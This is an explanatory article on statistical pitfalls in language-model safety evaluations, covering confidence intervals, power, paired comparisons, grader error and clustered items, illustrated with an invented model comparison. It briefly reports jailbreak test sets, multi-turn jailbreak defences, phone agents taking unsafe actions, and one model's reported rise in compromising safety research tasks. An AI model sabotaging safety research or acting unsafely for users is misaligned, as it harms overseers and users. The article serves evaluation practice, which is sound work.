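# Common statistical errors in language model safety evaluations and how reviewers can catch them

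## A safety evaluation as a statistical experiment

A safety evaluation estimates how often a language model behaves harmfully or breaks a rule under stated conditions. Evaluators give the model a set of items (test prompts or tasks), and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides which responses count as failures. The result is a failure rate, the share of attempts graded as failures. Developers publish these rates in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, and cite them as evidence that the release is safe enough. Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that regulators have begun to treat such evaluations as their main empirical basis for oversight.

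A safety evaluation is an experiment in which evaluators observe a few hundred or a few thousand attempts and draw a conclusion about millions they will never observe. Miller (2024) complained in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that people who write about evaluations had mostly ignored what other sciences know about planning and analysing experiments.

### An invented report

In a fictional example, a developer compares an old model, A, with a new model, B, trained by a new method. Both models attempt the same 200 items, once each. A fails on 30 and B on 20, so the failure rate falls from 15% to 10%. The items come from 20 templates with 10 variants each. For example, the variants of one template might make the same request for dangerous advice with a different substance or cover story each time. The items fall into ten categories of harm, and the developer compares the models in every category.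 In one severe category, B has 0 failures in 40 items. The developer trained only one model by the new method, and anyone can download the test set. The developer concludes that the new training method made the model safer.

The conclusion of this report could lack support even if every number in it were correct. The case is realistic. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), which tested AI agents that operate a web browser, also ran each combination of task and attack only once because of the cost, which it put at 10 to 50 cents a run. Some of its batches had 0 failures in 40, though it did report an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate.

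### From items to a claim

Chance makes a result vary from one repetition to the next, and this variation shrinks as the test includes more independent items. Bias shifts every repetition in the same direction, so a larger test with the same bias gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value.

Chance and bias can both affect the choice of items. If the developer had written a different 200 prompts, both models would have scored somewhat differently by chance. Bias depends on how the developer picked the prompts. Developers often pick hard items on purpose. For one set of tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. This is reasonable if the aim is to find weaknesses, but it complicates comparisons. If two models are equally safe overall but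 have different weak spots, a test made from the first model's weak spots will make the second look much better. OpenAI used attacker models to generate a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) with instructions to break previous GPT models, and it accordingly describes the lower scores of two earlier models as expected. Filtering has a related effect. For the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI dropped the items of one jailbreak test on which all its models had been consistently safe, which raises every model's measured failure rate.

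The next step is to run the attempts, and their results can vary because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. One item can produce a refusal on the first attempt and dangerous instructions on the second. The settings also affect results, in a systematic way. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it measures safety at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, to match the vast majority of use, and capability at maximum reasoning effort. Both choices are defensible, but the safety figures describe low-effort use, so a reader who cares about high-effort use needs other data. Mistakes also happen at this stage. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because of a misconfiguration in the earlier runs.

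A small bias can do the most harm in grading, because failures are usually rare. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 attempts. The grader catches 45 (90%) of the real failures and wrongly flags 19 (2%) of the 950 harmless responses. The measured failure rate is then 6.4% instead of 5%, and about three in ten of the recorded failures are false alarms. The measured rate would still be 6.4% with a million attempts. When one version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on the filtered jailbreak test, OpenAI investigated and traced some of the errors to the grader.

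To compute a failure rate, an evaluator has to choose whether to count prompts or responses. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported that four prompts produced at least one response worse than a standard refusal. The failure rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, but users receive individual responses, and those four prompts could have produced anywhere from 4 to 20 bad ones. As Kaur points out, a reader cannot recover the rate per response from what Anthropic published.

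The developer then makes a claim that nearly always goes further than the rate. In the invented report, the claim extends from 200 items to other items, from test prompts to real users, and from one trained model to a training method. Evidence for the first step gives little support for the other two. On the second step, Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely such tests resemble real attacks. Such claims also depend partly on judgement, which no formula captures. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty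 after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Standard error, confidence interval, p-value and power

Statistics can measure the part of the error that comes from chance. The basic measure is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that chance alone would produce. Suppose a model fails on exactly 10% of a vast pool of items, and an evaluation draws 200 of them independently. The expected number of failures is 20, but the actual number typically differs from that by about 4.2, so the standard error of the failure rate is about 2.1 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

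A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the standard error by a method that, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, would produce ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. For 20 failures in 200 independent items, the interval is roughly 6% to 14%, or about two standard errors either side of the observed 10%. This two-standard-error approximation breaks down when failures are very few. The interval also accounts only for random error. With the faulty grader above, it would center on about 6.4%, and with enough attempts it would become narrow enough to exclude the true value.

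When comparing two models, researchers often report a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both models had the same failure rate. Suppose two models behave alike on all but 12 items, and only the old model fails on 10 of those 12. If the models were equally safe and the items independent, each of the 12 would be a coin toss. A split of 10 to 2 or worse, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time, so the p-value is 0.04. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The probability that the models are equally safe also depends on how plausible an improvement was before the test, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean that this probability is 4%.

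Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Kaur simulated comparing a model that fails on 1% of prompts with one that fails on 0.5%, using 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The test detected the difference 22.6% of the time. Reaching 80% power, a common target, would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

When a test has low power, a non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing changed. GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor on hateful requests that combine text and images, and OpenAI described the regression as not statistically significant. Chance could plausibly have produced the drop, but the model may still have gotten worse. The result is reassuring only if the test had enough power to detect a drop large enough to matter.

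### These items, or others like them

A failure rate can estimate two different quantities, which need different uncertainty intervals. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally distinguishes them in terms of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the potential items similar to those in the benchmark. The same distinction applies to failure rates.

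Two extreme cases show why the distinction matters. Suppose a model fails on 20 of 200 items in a single run. In the first case, it always fails on those 20 and never on the other 180. A second run would give 20 failures again, so its failure rate on this test is exactly 10%. Its rate on similar items is still uncertain, because a different 200 might have included 14 items it fails on, or 27. In the second case, the model has a 10% chance of failing on each item. A second run on the same items could easily give 14 or 27 failures, so even its rate on this test is uncertain. With one run per item, as in the invented report, reviewers cannot tell which case applies.

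Real tests contain both patterns. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and performance varied more from one question to the next. On questions about formal fallacies, the models were less consistent on each question, and performance varied less between questions.

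Miller makes the same separation algebraically. The variance of the estimated score (the square of its standard error) is the sum of two parts, divided by the number of items. The first part comes from differences between items, and the second from the model's inconsistency on a single item. Running each item several times and averaging shrinks only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6. Unlimited repetition would therefore remove two-thirds of the variance, and only more items would reduce the rest. An evaluator needs to count the differences between items only when generalizing from these exact items to similar ones.

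This is why the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The textbook standard error, which is the standard deviation of the item scores divided by the square root of the number of items, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy when items are independent, but its intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy. As an alternative, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate both item difficulty and the language models' ability. The mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions about the data.

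The generalized rate is nearly always the relevant one for a safety claim, because few users will type the test items word for word. The hypothetical developer's conclusion is about this rate. "Similar items" would include new templates as well as new variants of the existing 20, but the developer has data on only those 20 templates.

### How often evaluators leave this out

The best count comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Of these, 16.0%, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 7.0% chose their items purely by random sampling, which the standard formulas assume. The 445 were drawn from 46,114 papers from three leading machine learning conferences (2018 to 2024) and three leading language processing conferences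 (2020 to 2024). A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection.

The figure has limits. One main reviewer coded each paper, and when a second reviewer read a random 46 of them, agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. That is mediocre, but the average covers 30 questions, many of them matters of opinion, and it should be easier to agree on whether a paper contains an error bar than on most of the others. Coverage is the bigger problem. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, the category closest to safety, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they miss benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The count also stops in 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, still relies on it.

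There is much less evidence on system cards. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result reported with exact numbers of both failures and attempts. None of the nine gave enough information to judge how strongly results on related items were correlated. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three cards from spring 2025 against a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. All three developers had used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave labelled confidence intervals for it. However, Google DeepMind left out the scores of human experts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both included.

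There seems to be no published audit of statistical reporting in the system cards of 2026. The closest is Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which deals mainly with transparency and whether outsiders can check the results. It reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, and it objects that Anthropic placed real safety regressions beneath a reassuring headline, including a roughly sevenfold rise in how often the model compromised safety research tasks in outside tests.

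The recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents quoted above show that some developers now report uncertainty for at least some safety results, but they are too small a sample, from only two companies, to show how common any practice is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% confidence intervals beside the refusal rates on its fixed set of jailbreaks. Those intervals may be too narrow if OpenAI treated the prompts as independent, because a single attacker model wrote half the prompts in each of these tests, and prompts from one source tend to succeed or fail together.

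## Check that every failure rate has a valid confidence interval

The invented report gives failure rates of 15% for model A and 10% for model B, with no confidence interval for either. A reviewer can calculate both intervals from the counts, which are 30 and 20 failures in 200 items. The choice of formula hardly matters at counts like these, but it matters much more when there are few failures.

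### Four formulas for one rate

If p is the observed failure rate and n is the number of items, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the standard error. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the center. The formula can use this distribution because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows it, even when each result is only a pass or a fail. For 20 failures in 200, the formula gives an interval of 5.8% to 14.2%.

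For 2 failures in 40 items, the 95% Wald interval runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The lower limit falls below zero on any test of 14 or more items with one, two or three failures. The problem is that the formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, so a sample that has unusually few failures by chance produces both too low an estimate and too narrow an interval.

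The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, measures each possible true rate against its own standard error. Take 16% as a candidate for the 2-in-40 result. If the true rate were 16%, the standard error with 40 items would be 5.8 points. The observed 5% is 11 points away, or 1.9 standard errors, so 16% stays in the interval. The usual formula rules 16% out because it divides the same 11 points by the standard error at 5%, which is only 3.4 points. Solving for the two candidates that lie exactly 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate gives, with z = 1.96,

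(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its upper limit is the true rate that would produce a result this low or lower 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the true rate that would produce a result this high or higher 2.5% of the time. For 2 failures in 40, the interval runs from 0.6% to 16.9%. The method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but its intervals are usually wider than necessary.

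The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believed about the failure rate before the test. If the prior is uniform, meaning that it treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then x failures in n items give a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1, and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval, which is how many readers wrongly interpret a confidence interval. The prior has some influence in small tests. A uniform prior works like one extra failure and one extra success, and it treats a failure rate above 50% as just as likely as one below, which few people would believe of a recent model.

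| Method | 20 failures in 200 | 2 failures in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 5.8% to 14.2% | −1.8% to 11.8% |
| Wilson | 6.6% to 14.9% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 6.2% to 15.0% | 0.6% to 16.9% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 6.6% to 14.9% | 1.5% to 16.5% |

A safety claim usually depends on the upper limit of the confidence interval. The four methods give upper limits within one percentage point of each other in the larger test, but the usual formula's limit is almost five points too low in the smaller one.

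### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), measured how often the intervals from these methods contain the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. At 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short of 95%. Wilson and Beta intervals performed well even in small tests.

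The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it can be larger near zero, where safety failure rates lie. Reviewers can calculate the coverage for a single rate exactly. If the true failure rate is 5% and the test has 100 items, the usual interval contains the true rate only 88% of the time, while the Wilson interval contains it 97% of the time. When the usual interval misses, it almost always lies entirely below the true rate, which makes the model look safer than it is. This happens when the test records two or fewer failures, which occurs about 12% of the time.

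Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran simulations with true rates closer to those in safety evaluations, including 2%, 5% and 10%. The Wilson interval again performed best or nearly best for a single pass-or-fail rate, as did a Beta interval with a slightly different prior. Most bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than their stated confidence level, and Arawjo advises against them for fewer than 100 items.

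Wilson is therefore a sensible default. Its 95% coverage is an average across true failure rates, so coverage can be lower at particular rates. With 100 items and a true rate of 0.17%, the interval misses the true rate whenever there is at least one failure, which happens about 16% of the time. Those misses overstate the failure rate, so they do little harm to a safety claim. Clopper-Pearson is suitable when coverage must be guaranteed to be at least 95%, such as for a release rule with a fixed maximum failure rate. The Beta interval is the easiest to extend to more complicated designs, including Bowyer and colleagues' model for clustered items.

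The usual formula is fine when there are many failures and many passes. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it works with thousands of items, but they decline to name a threshold and argue that the better methods take no extra effort. The number of failures is a better guide than the number of items, because the formula still gives a negative lower limit with 3 failures in 5,000 items.

### Error bars that show one standard error

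Error bars in published charts can mislead, because many extend only one standard error either side of the estimate. Such a bar contains the true value about 68% of the time, but Arawjo argues in a blog post, *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, that readers assume it almost certainly does.

In the invented report, bars of one standard error would run from 12.5% to 17.5% for model A and from 7.9% to 12.1% for model B. They don't overlap, so a reader who took them for 95% intervals would see a clear improvement. The Wilson intervals are 10.7% to 20.6% and 6.6% to 14.9%, which overlap by about four points. But overlap doesn't rule out a significant difference. As Arawjo notes, two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Models A and B also attempted the same items, so the right comparison is item by item.

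In an informal survey, mostly of capability results, Arawjo found that AI developers who plot error bars usually plot standard errors, often without a clear label. Scale AI published a plus-or-minus figure without saying what it was. METR, a research organization, was the only group Arawjo found using 95% intervals. Reviewers of safety results can expect the same problem. They can usually identify an unlabelled bar by calculating the standard error from the rate and the number of items. For a rate of 10% on 200 items, a half-width of about 2.1 points is one standard error, and a half-width of about 4.2 points is a 95% interval.

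An error bar's label can also be unclear about which source of chance the bar covers. Arawjo quotes an Anthropic caption, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." Taken literally, the caption describes resampling the attempts at each problem while keeping the problems fixed, so the bars would leave out the differences between problems.

### Whether a fixed test set needs an interval

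Some researchers argue that a rate on a fixed test set needs no interval. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, tested eight AI agents that operate a phone. They took 700 moments from real phone use at which the next action could cause harm, such as when a subscription page appears though the user asked only to download a song. They classified each agent's action as safe, unsafe, or neither. Their main analysis covers the 684 moments that a program could score. They report no error bars for individual agents because they regard the percentages as "exact corpus-level measurements on fixed evaluation sets", not estimates from repeated training runs.

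A failure rate needs no confidence interval when it only describes what happened in the test. Claude Opus 4.6 took the unsafe action at 54 of the 684 moments, and an interval would not make that count more accurate. The same is true when the test set includes every case the claim covers. If a developer keeps a list of 60 past incidents and reports that the new model repeats 3 of them, the repeat rate for that list is exactly 5%.

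It is already weaker for a claim about how an agent behaves on these 684 moments in general, because a second run might go differently. It fails for claims about other moments, which are the ones Tang and colleagues care about. They conclude that general skill with a phone does not reliably predict safe choices, and that is a claim about what Keller and colleagues call generalized accuracy. The uncertainty comes from the choice of moments, so it doesn't matter that nobody retrained the models.

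The counts in the paper's appendix are enough to calculate the missing intervals. Tang and colleagues base what they call their clearest evidence on two comparisons. The first is that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third in general phone use but first in safe choices, among the cases where an agent took either the safe or the unsafe action. Claude chose safely in 396 of 450 such cases (88.0%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 424 of 495 (85.7%). The Wilson intervals are 84.7% to 90.7% and 82.3% to 88.5%, so Claude could easily lose first place on a new set of cases. The second comparison is much stronger. MobileAgent 3.5 was close behind Claude in general phone use but chose safely in only 109 of 347 cases (31.4%), with an interval of 26.8% to 36.5%. Tang and colleagues say that they rely on converging patterns and not on small gaps between neighbouring models, which is true of this second comparison, but readers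 needed the intervals to see which gaps were small.

Even those intervals understate the uncertainty, because the researchers chose the 700 moments from 736 candidates to cover a good range of situations instead of sampling them at random from phone use.

### What the interval leaves out when the grader makes mistakes

All the intervals so far assume that the grader's verdicts are correct, so they leave out grader error, which can be large. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation. It reports statistics well, giving the number of dialogues behind each safety rate and a Wilson half-width for nearly every one. On a set of 1,400 dialogues called CoSafe, an undefended Llama model gave safe answers 84.9% of the time, plus or minus 1.8 points. The researchers then graded the same tests with five other graders.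 Across all six, the model's safe rate ranged from 42.4% to 97.4%, a 55-point spread that the 1.8-point margin didn't reflect. The researchers' best method mostly kept its lead across graders, which suggests that comparisons between methods can depend less on the grader than absolute rates do.

If evaluators know how often the grader errs, they can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it correctly passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978, from simple bookkeeping. The grader's recorded failures are the real failures it catches plus the harmless responses it wrongly flags:

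observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If model B's grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the observed 10% becomes (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.75, or about 6.7%. In a test of 200 items, the grader would have caught about 11 of roughly 13 real failures and raised about 9 false alarms. If the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on model A, the formula turns model A's 15% into 13.3%, and the gap between the models grows from 5 points to 6.7.

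The interval has to be corrected too. Putting the Wilson limits for model B through the formula gives 2.1% to 13.3%, a third wider than before, because the formula divides by 0.75. For a grader that guessed at random, this denominator would be zero, and the grader's labels would give no information about the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of the denominator, and that with a weak grader the corrected rate can have a larger average error than the raw one.

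This calculation still treats sensitivity and specificity as known, but evaluators have to estimate both from a sample of human-labelled responses. Suppose the specificity of 0.95 came from 100 harmless responses, of which the grader passed 95. The Wilson interval for specificity is then 88.8% to 97.8%. The corrected failure rate for model B is about 10% if specificity is 97.8%, and negative if it is 88.8%. A sample of 100 labels therefore leaves the corrected rate almost anywhere between zero and the original figure. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one dataset was estimated from only 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

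*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this extra uncertainty, and a way to choose which responses to label to make the interval as short as possible. Simulation also works. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether pairs drawn from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. Measured against human labels, the model's sensitivity was 61 in 70 and its specificity was 91 in 94. The researchers then resampled the papers, drew new values of sensitivity and specificity consistent with those counts, and applied the correction. They repeated these steps 10,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

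A confidence interval formula cannot correct for a grader that flags no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for AI agents handling real transactions that detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it reported a failure rate of 0%, and only human review could have bounded the true rate.

### Significance tests on a grader's verdicts

Researchers often check a model grader against a few human labels, report good agreement, and then run their statistical tests on the grader's verdicts as though people had made them. Arawjo found that this produces far too many false findings. The simulations compared groups with no real difference between them, so a sound test at the usual threshold should have found a difference only about 5% of the time. For pass-or-fail verdicts, better agreement reduced false findings, but in one setting with a kappa (chance-corrected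 agreement) of 0.81, the tests still found a difference about 37% of the time. For ratings on a five-point scale, false findings peaked when several common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers conventionally call "almost perfect".

An agreement score summarizes all of a grader's errors together, so it doesn't show whether they favor one model and create a false difference between two. The faulty grader described earlier turned a true failure rate of 5% into a measured 6.4%. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of a new model's harmless responses instead of 2%, perhaps because the new model explains its refusals at more length. If the new model's true failure rate is also 5%, its measured rate is 9.3%. With 2,000 independent attempts per model, the p-value for this false difference is below 0.001.

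Arawjo demonstrates the problem on 860 real essays by students learning English, written on four topics. Six models graded the essays, and their average scores agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually describe as substantial. A standard test on the models' scores found a difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002). Trained people had also scored all 860 essays, and their scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Although this example uses essay grading, the same error can occur in the same way in safety evaluations.

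Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which combines many machine verdicts with a small random sample of human ones. In its simplest form, the analyst takes the grader's average over all items and adds the average of the human verdict minus the grader's in the labelled sample. If a grader flags 10% of 2,000 responses, and it flags 11 of a random 100 while people flag 7 of the same 100, the estimate falls from 10% to 6%. The interval reflects how much people and the grader disagreed in those 100 cases. Because the analyst labels a sample for each model, the method also handles a grader that favors one model, unlike a single shared estimate of sensitivity and specificity. On the essays, the corrected test gave a p-value of 0.31. When Arawjo repeated it with 300 different random samples of human labels, the test found a difference in 5.0% of them.

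For the method to work, evaluators must choose the labelled items at random and must not use them to tune the grader. Arawjo advises at least 30 human labels per model and sets an absolute minimum of 15. With 30 human labels, 300 machine verdicts and a grader whose agreement with people is at the low end of "substantial", the machine verdicts are worth only about 17 extra human labels. If a test is small enough for people to grade every response, as the invented report's 400-response test probably is, they may as well do so.

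### What a reviewer can recompute from a count and a total

A reviewer needs only the number of failures and the total to compute the basic interval, whereas checking a grader requires labels that only the developer may have. SciPy, a free Python library, computes both the Wilson and the Clopper-Pearson interval with a single function, and evalstats, the software that accompanies Arawjo's paper, chooses a method automatically. If a report gives a percentage and a total but no count, the reviewer can usually work out the count. For example, 7.9% of 684 has to be 54, because 53 would round to 7.7% and 55 to 8.0%.

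With 40 items and one attempt at each, every possible failure rate is a multiple of 2.5%. A reported rate of 4% means the developer dropped some items, averaged several attempts or made an error, and the reviewer should ask which. The reviewer can also compare the recomputed upper limit with the wording of the claim. If the invented report said model B fails "less than 12% of the time", its data would not support the claim, because the upper limit is 14.9%.

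Reviewers can't do any of this with a percentage alone, so the total is the first thing to request. The recomputed interval is usually a best case. A count of 20 in 200 does not show that the 200 items came from only 20 templates, and this reuse probably makes the true uncertainty larger than any of the four formulas indicates.

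## Check that there are enough independent items for the comparison

The invented report claims that model B is safer than model A, so its main result is the 5-point fall in the failure rate. A reviewer who has only the two failure counts has to treat them as separate samples of 200 items. If both models had the same failure rate, the best estimate of it would be 12.5% (50 failures in 400 attempts), and the difference between two such samples would have a standard error of

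√(2 × 0.125 × 0.875 / 200) = 3.3 percentage points

The observed 5-point difference is about 1.5 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.13. We can't conclude much about model B from this, because a test of this size would usually miss a real 5-point improvement.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

A difference is significant at the usual threshold when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For the test to find a significant difference 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total. With a standard error of 3.3 points, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 9 points, so B's true failure rate would have to be about 6% for a test of this size to distinguish it reliably from A's 15%. If the true rates are 15% and 10%, the unpaired test finds a significant difference only about a third of the time.

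Rearranging the same relation gives the number of independent items that each model needs:

n = 2 × 2.80² × μ(1 − μ) / δ²

Here μ is the average of the two rates and δ is the difference to detect. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 15% rate takes 686 items per model. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) uses this formula for success rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest, and calculates that detecting the same 5-point difference takes about 1,600 attempts.

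When failures are rare, detecting a difference of a given number of percentage points takes fewer items, but the differences that matter are also much smaller. Kaur calculated that telling a 1% failure rate from 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts with a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test needs 4,670. None of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 80% power for this comparison. Power ranged from 14.9% with the 250 prompts of XSTest to 59.3% with the 2,100 questions of a SafetyBench subset. If the starting rate were 8% instead of 1%, half of the suites would be large enough to detect a drop to 4%. These figures depend only on the number of items and the assumed rates, so they don't measure the suites' quality.

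The δ in the formula should be the smallest change that would affect a decision, chosen before the test. Some analysts instead use the observed difference and report the resulting power. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) avoids using that figure to judge whether a ranking is real, and notes that for a single comparison, a ratio computed from the observed difference adds no information beyond the p-value.

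### Compare the models item by item

Models A and B attempted the same 200 items, and the unpaired calculation ignores this. Suppose the developer releases the result for each item:

| | B failed | B passed |
|---|---|---|
| A failed | 18 | 12 |
| A passed | 2 | 168 |

As in the earlier coin-toss example, only the items on which the models disagree count. Here there are 14, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, is

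2 × (91 + 14 + 1) / 2¹⁴ = 0.013

where 91, 14 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13 and 14 heads in 14 coin tosses. This is McNemar's exact test, a version of a method that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

The same 5-point difference now looks like much stronger evidence because both models answered the same prompts, some of which are hard for both. With two separate samples, one model could do worse because it drew more of the hard prompts. Using the same prompts removes that source of chance and lowers the standard error of the difference from 3.3 points to 1.8.

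Much of the current advice on this point goes back to Miller, who calls the gain from pairing a "free" reduction in variance. When a report gives each model's standard error and the correlation between their scores, a reviewer can compute the paired standard error without the item results:

SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

The correlation between A and B is 0.70. Miller recommends that developers publish it along with the paired difference and its standard error.

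Pairing can make a comparison much more precise. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) looked for small losses of accuracy after engineers make a model cheaper to run. They calculate that treating the scores as independent overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 when two versions each score about 50% and disagree on about 10% of items. Their paired test detected a drop of 0.79 points in one Llama model, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Kotawala compared five open models on four public benchmarks and found that an unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as a paired one. For A and B, an unpaired test would need a little over three times as many items as a paired test, which could detect a 5-point difference with 212 independent items.

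To plan a paired test, an evaluator has to guess how often the models will disagree, because the required number of items rises roughly in proportion to that rate. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of hidden biases in model decisions, the two versions of an input led to different decisions in 5% to 20% of pairs. Some planning methods include this guess without stating it. For example, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) fixed its sample size in advance at 197 conversations per model to compare each model with and without an added safety layer. It aimed to detect an effect of 0.20 on Cohen's h, a standardized scale on which 0.20 is roughly the gap between 50% and 60%. The sample size matches 2.80² / 0.20², which is right for a paired test only if the two sets of results have a correlation of about 0.5. At a correlation of 0.2, the study would need about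 314 conversations per model.

Reviewers often have only the total number of failures for each model. For example, a paper may report that model A failed 30 items and model B failed 20. If A failed every item that B failed, then 10 items were failed only by A and none only by B, which gives a p-value of 0.002. If the models never failed the same item, the split is 30 to 20 and the p-value is 0.20. The reviewer needs the results for each item to know which case is closer to the truth.

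### Allow for items that share a template

McNemar's test treats the 12 items that only A failed as independent evidence. If they come from 12 different templates, the new model does better on a wide range of requests. If most are variants of two or three templates, the training may have fixed little more than those prompts, and a new set of templates might show no improvement.

The design effect measures how much this matters. Suppose each cluster has m items and the results of any two items in a cluster have correlation r. The variance of the cluster's total contains m variances, one for each item, and m(m − 1) covariances, each r times as large as a variance. Compared with m independent items, the variance is larger by a factor of

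1 + (m − 1)r

For a comparison, r is the correlation between the paired differences (A's result minus B's on the same item) for variants of the same template. Variants are no more alike than unrelated items when r is 0, and each template counts as one item, however many variants it has, when r is 1.

The invented test has 10 variants per template. With an assumed correlation of 0.2 between variants of the same template, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The effective sample size is 200 / 2.8, or about 71 items, and the standard error grows by a factor of √2.8, from 1.8 points to 3.1. The p-value is now about 0.10.

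| Analysis of the same data | Standard error | 95% interval for the fall | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 3.3 points | −1.5 to 11.5 | 0.13 |
| Paired by item | 1.8 points | 1.4 to 8.6 | 0.013 |
| Paired, with templates as clusters | 3.1 points | −1.0 to 11.0 | 0.10 |

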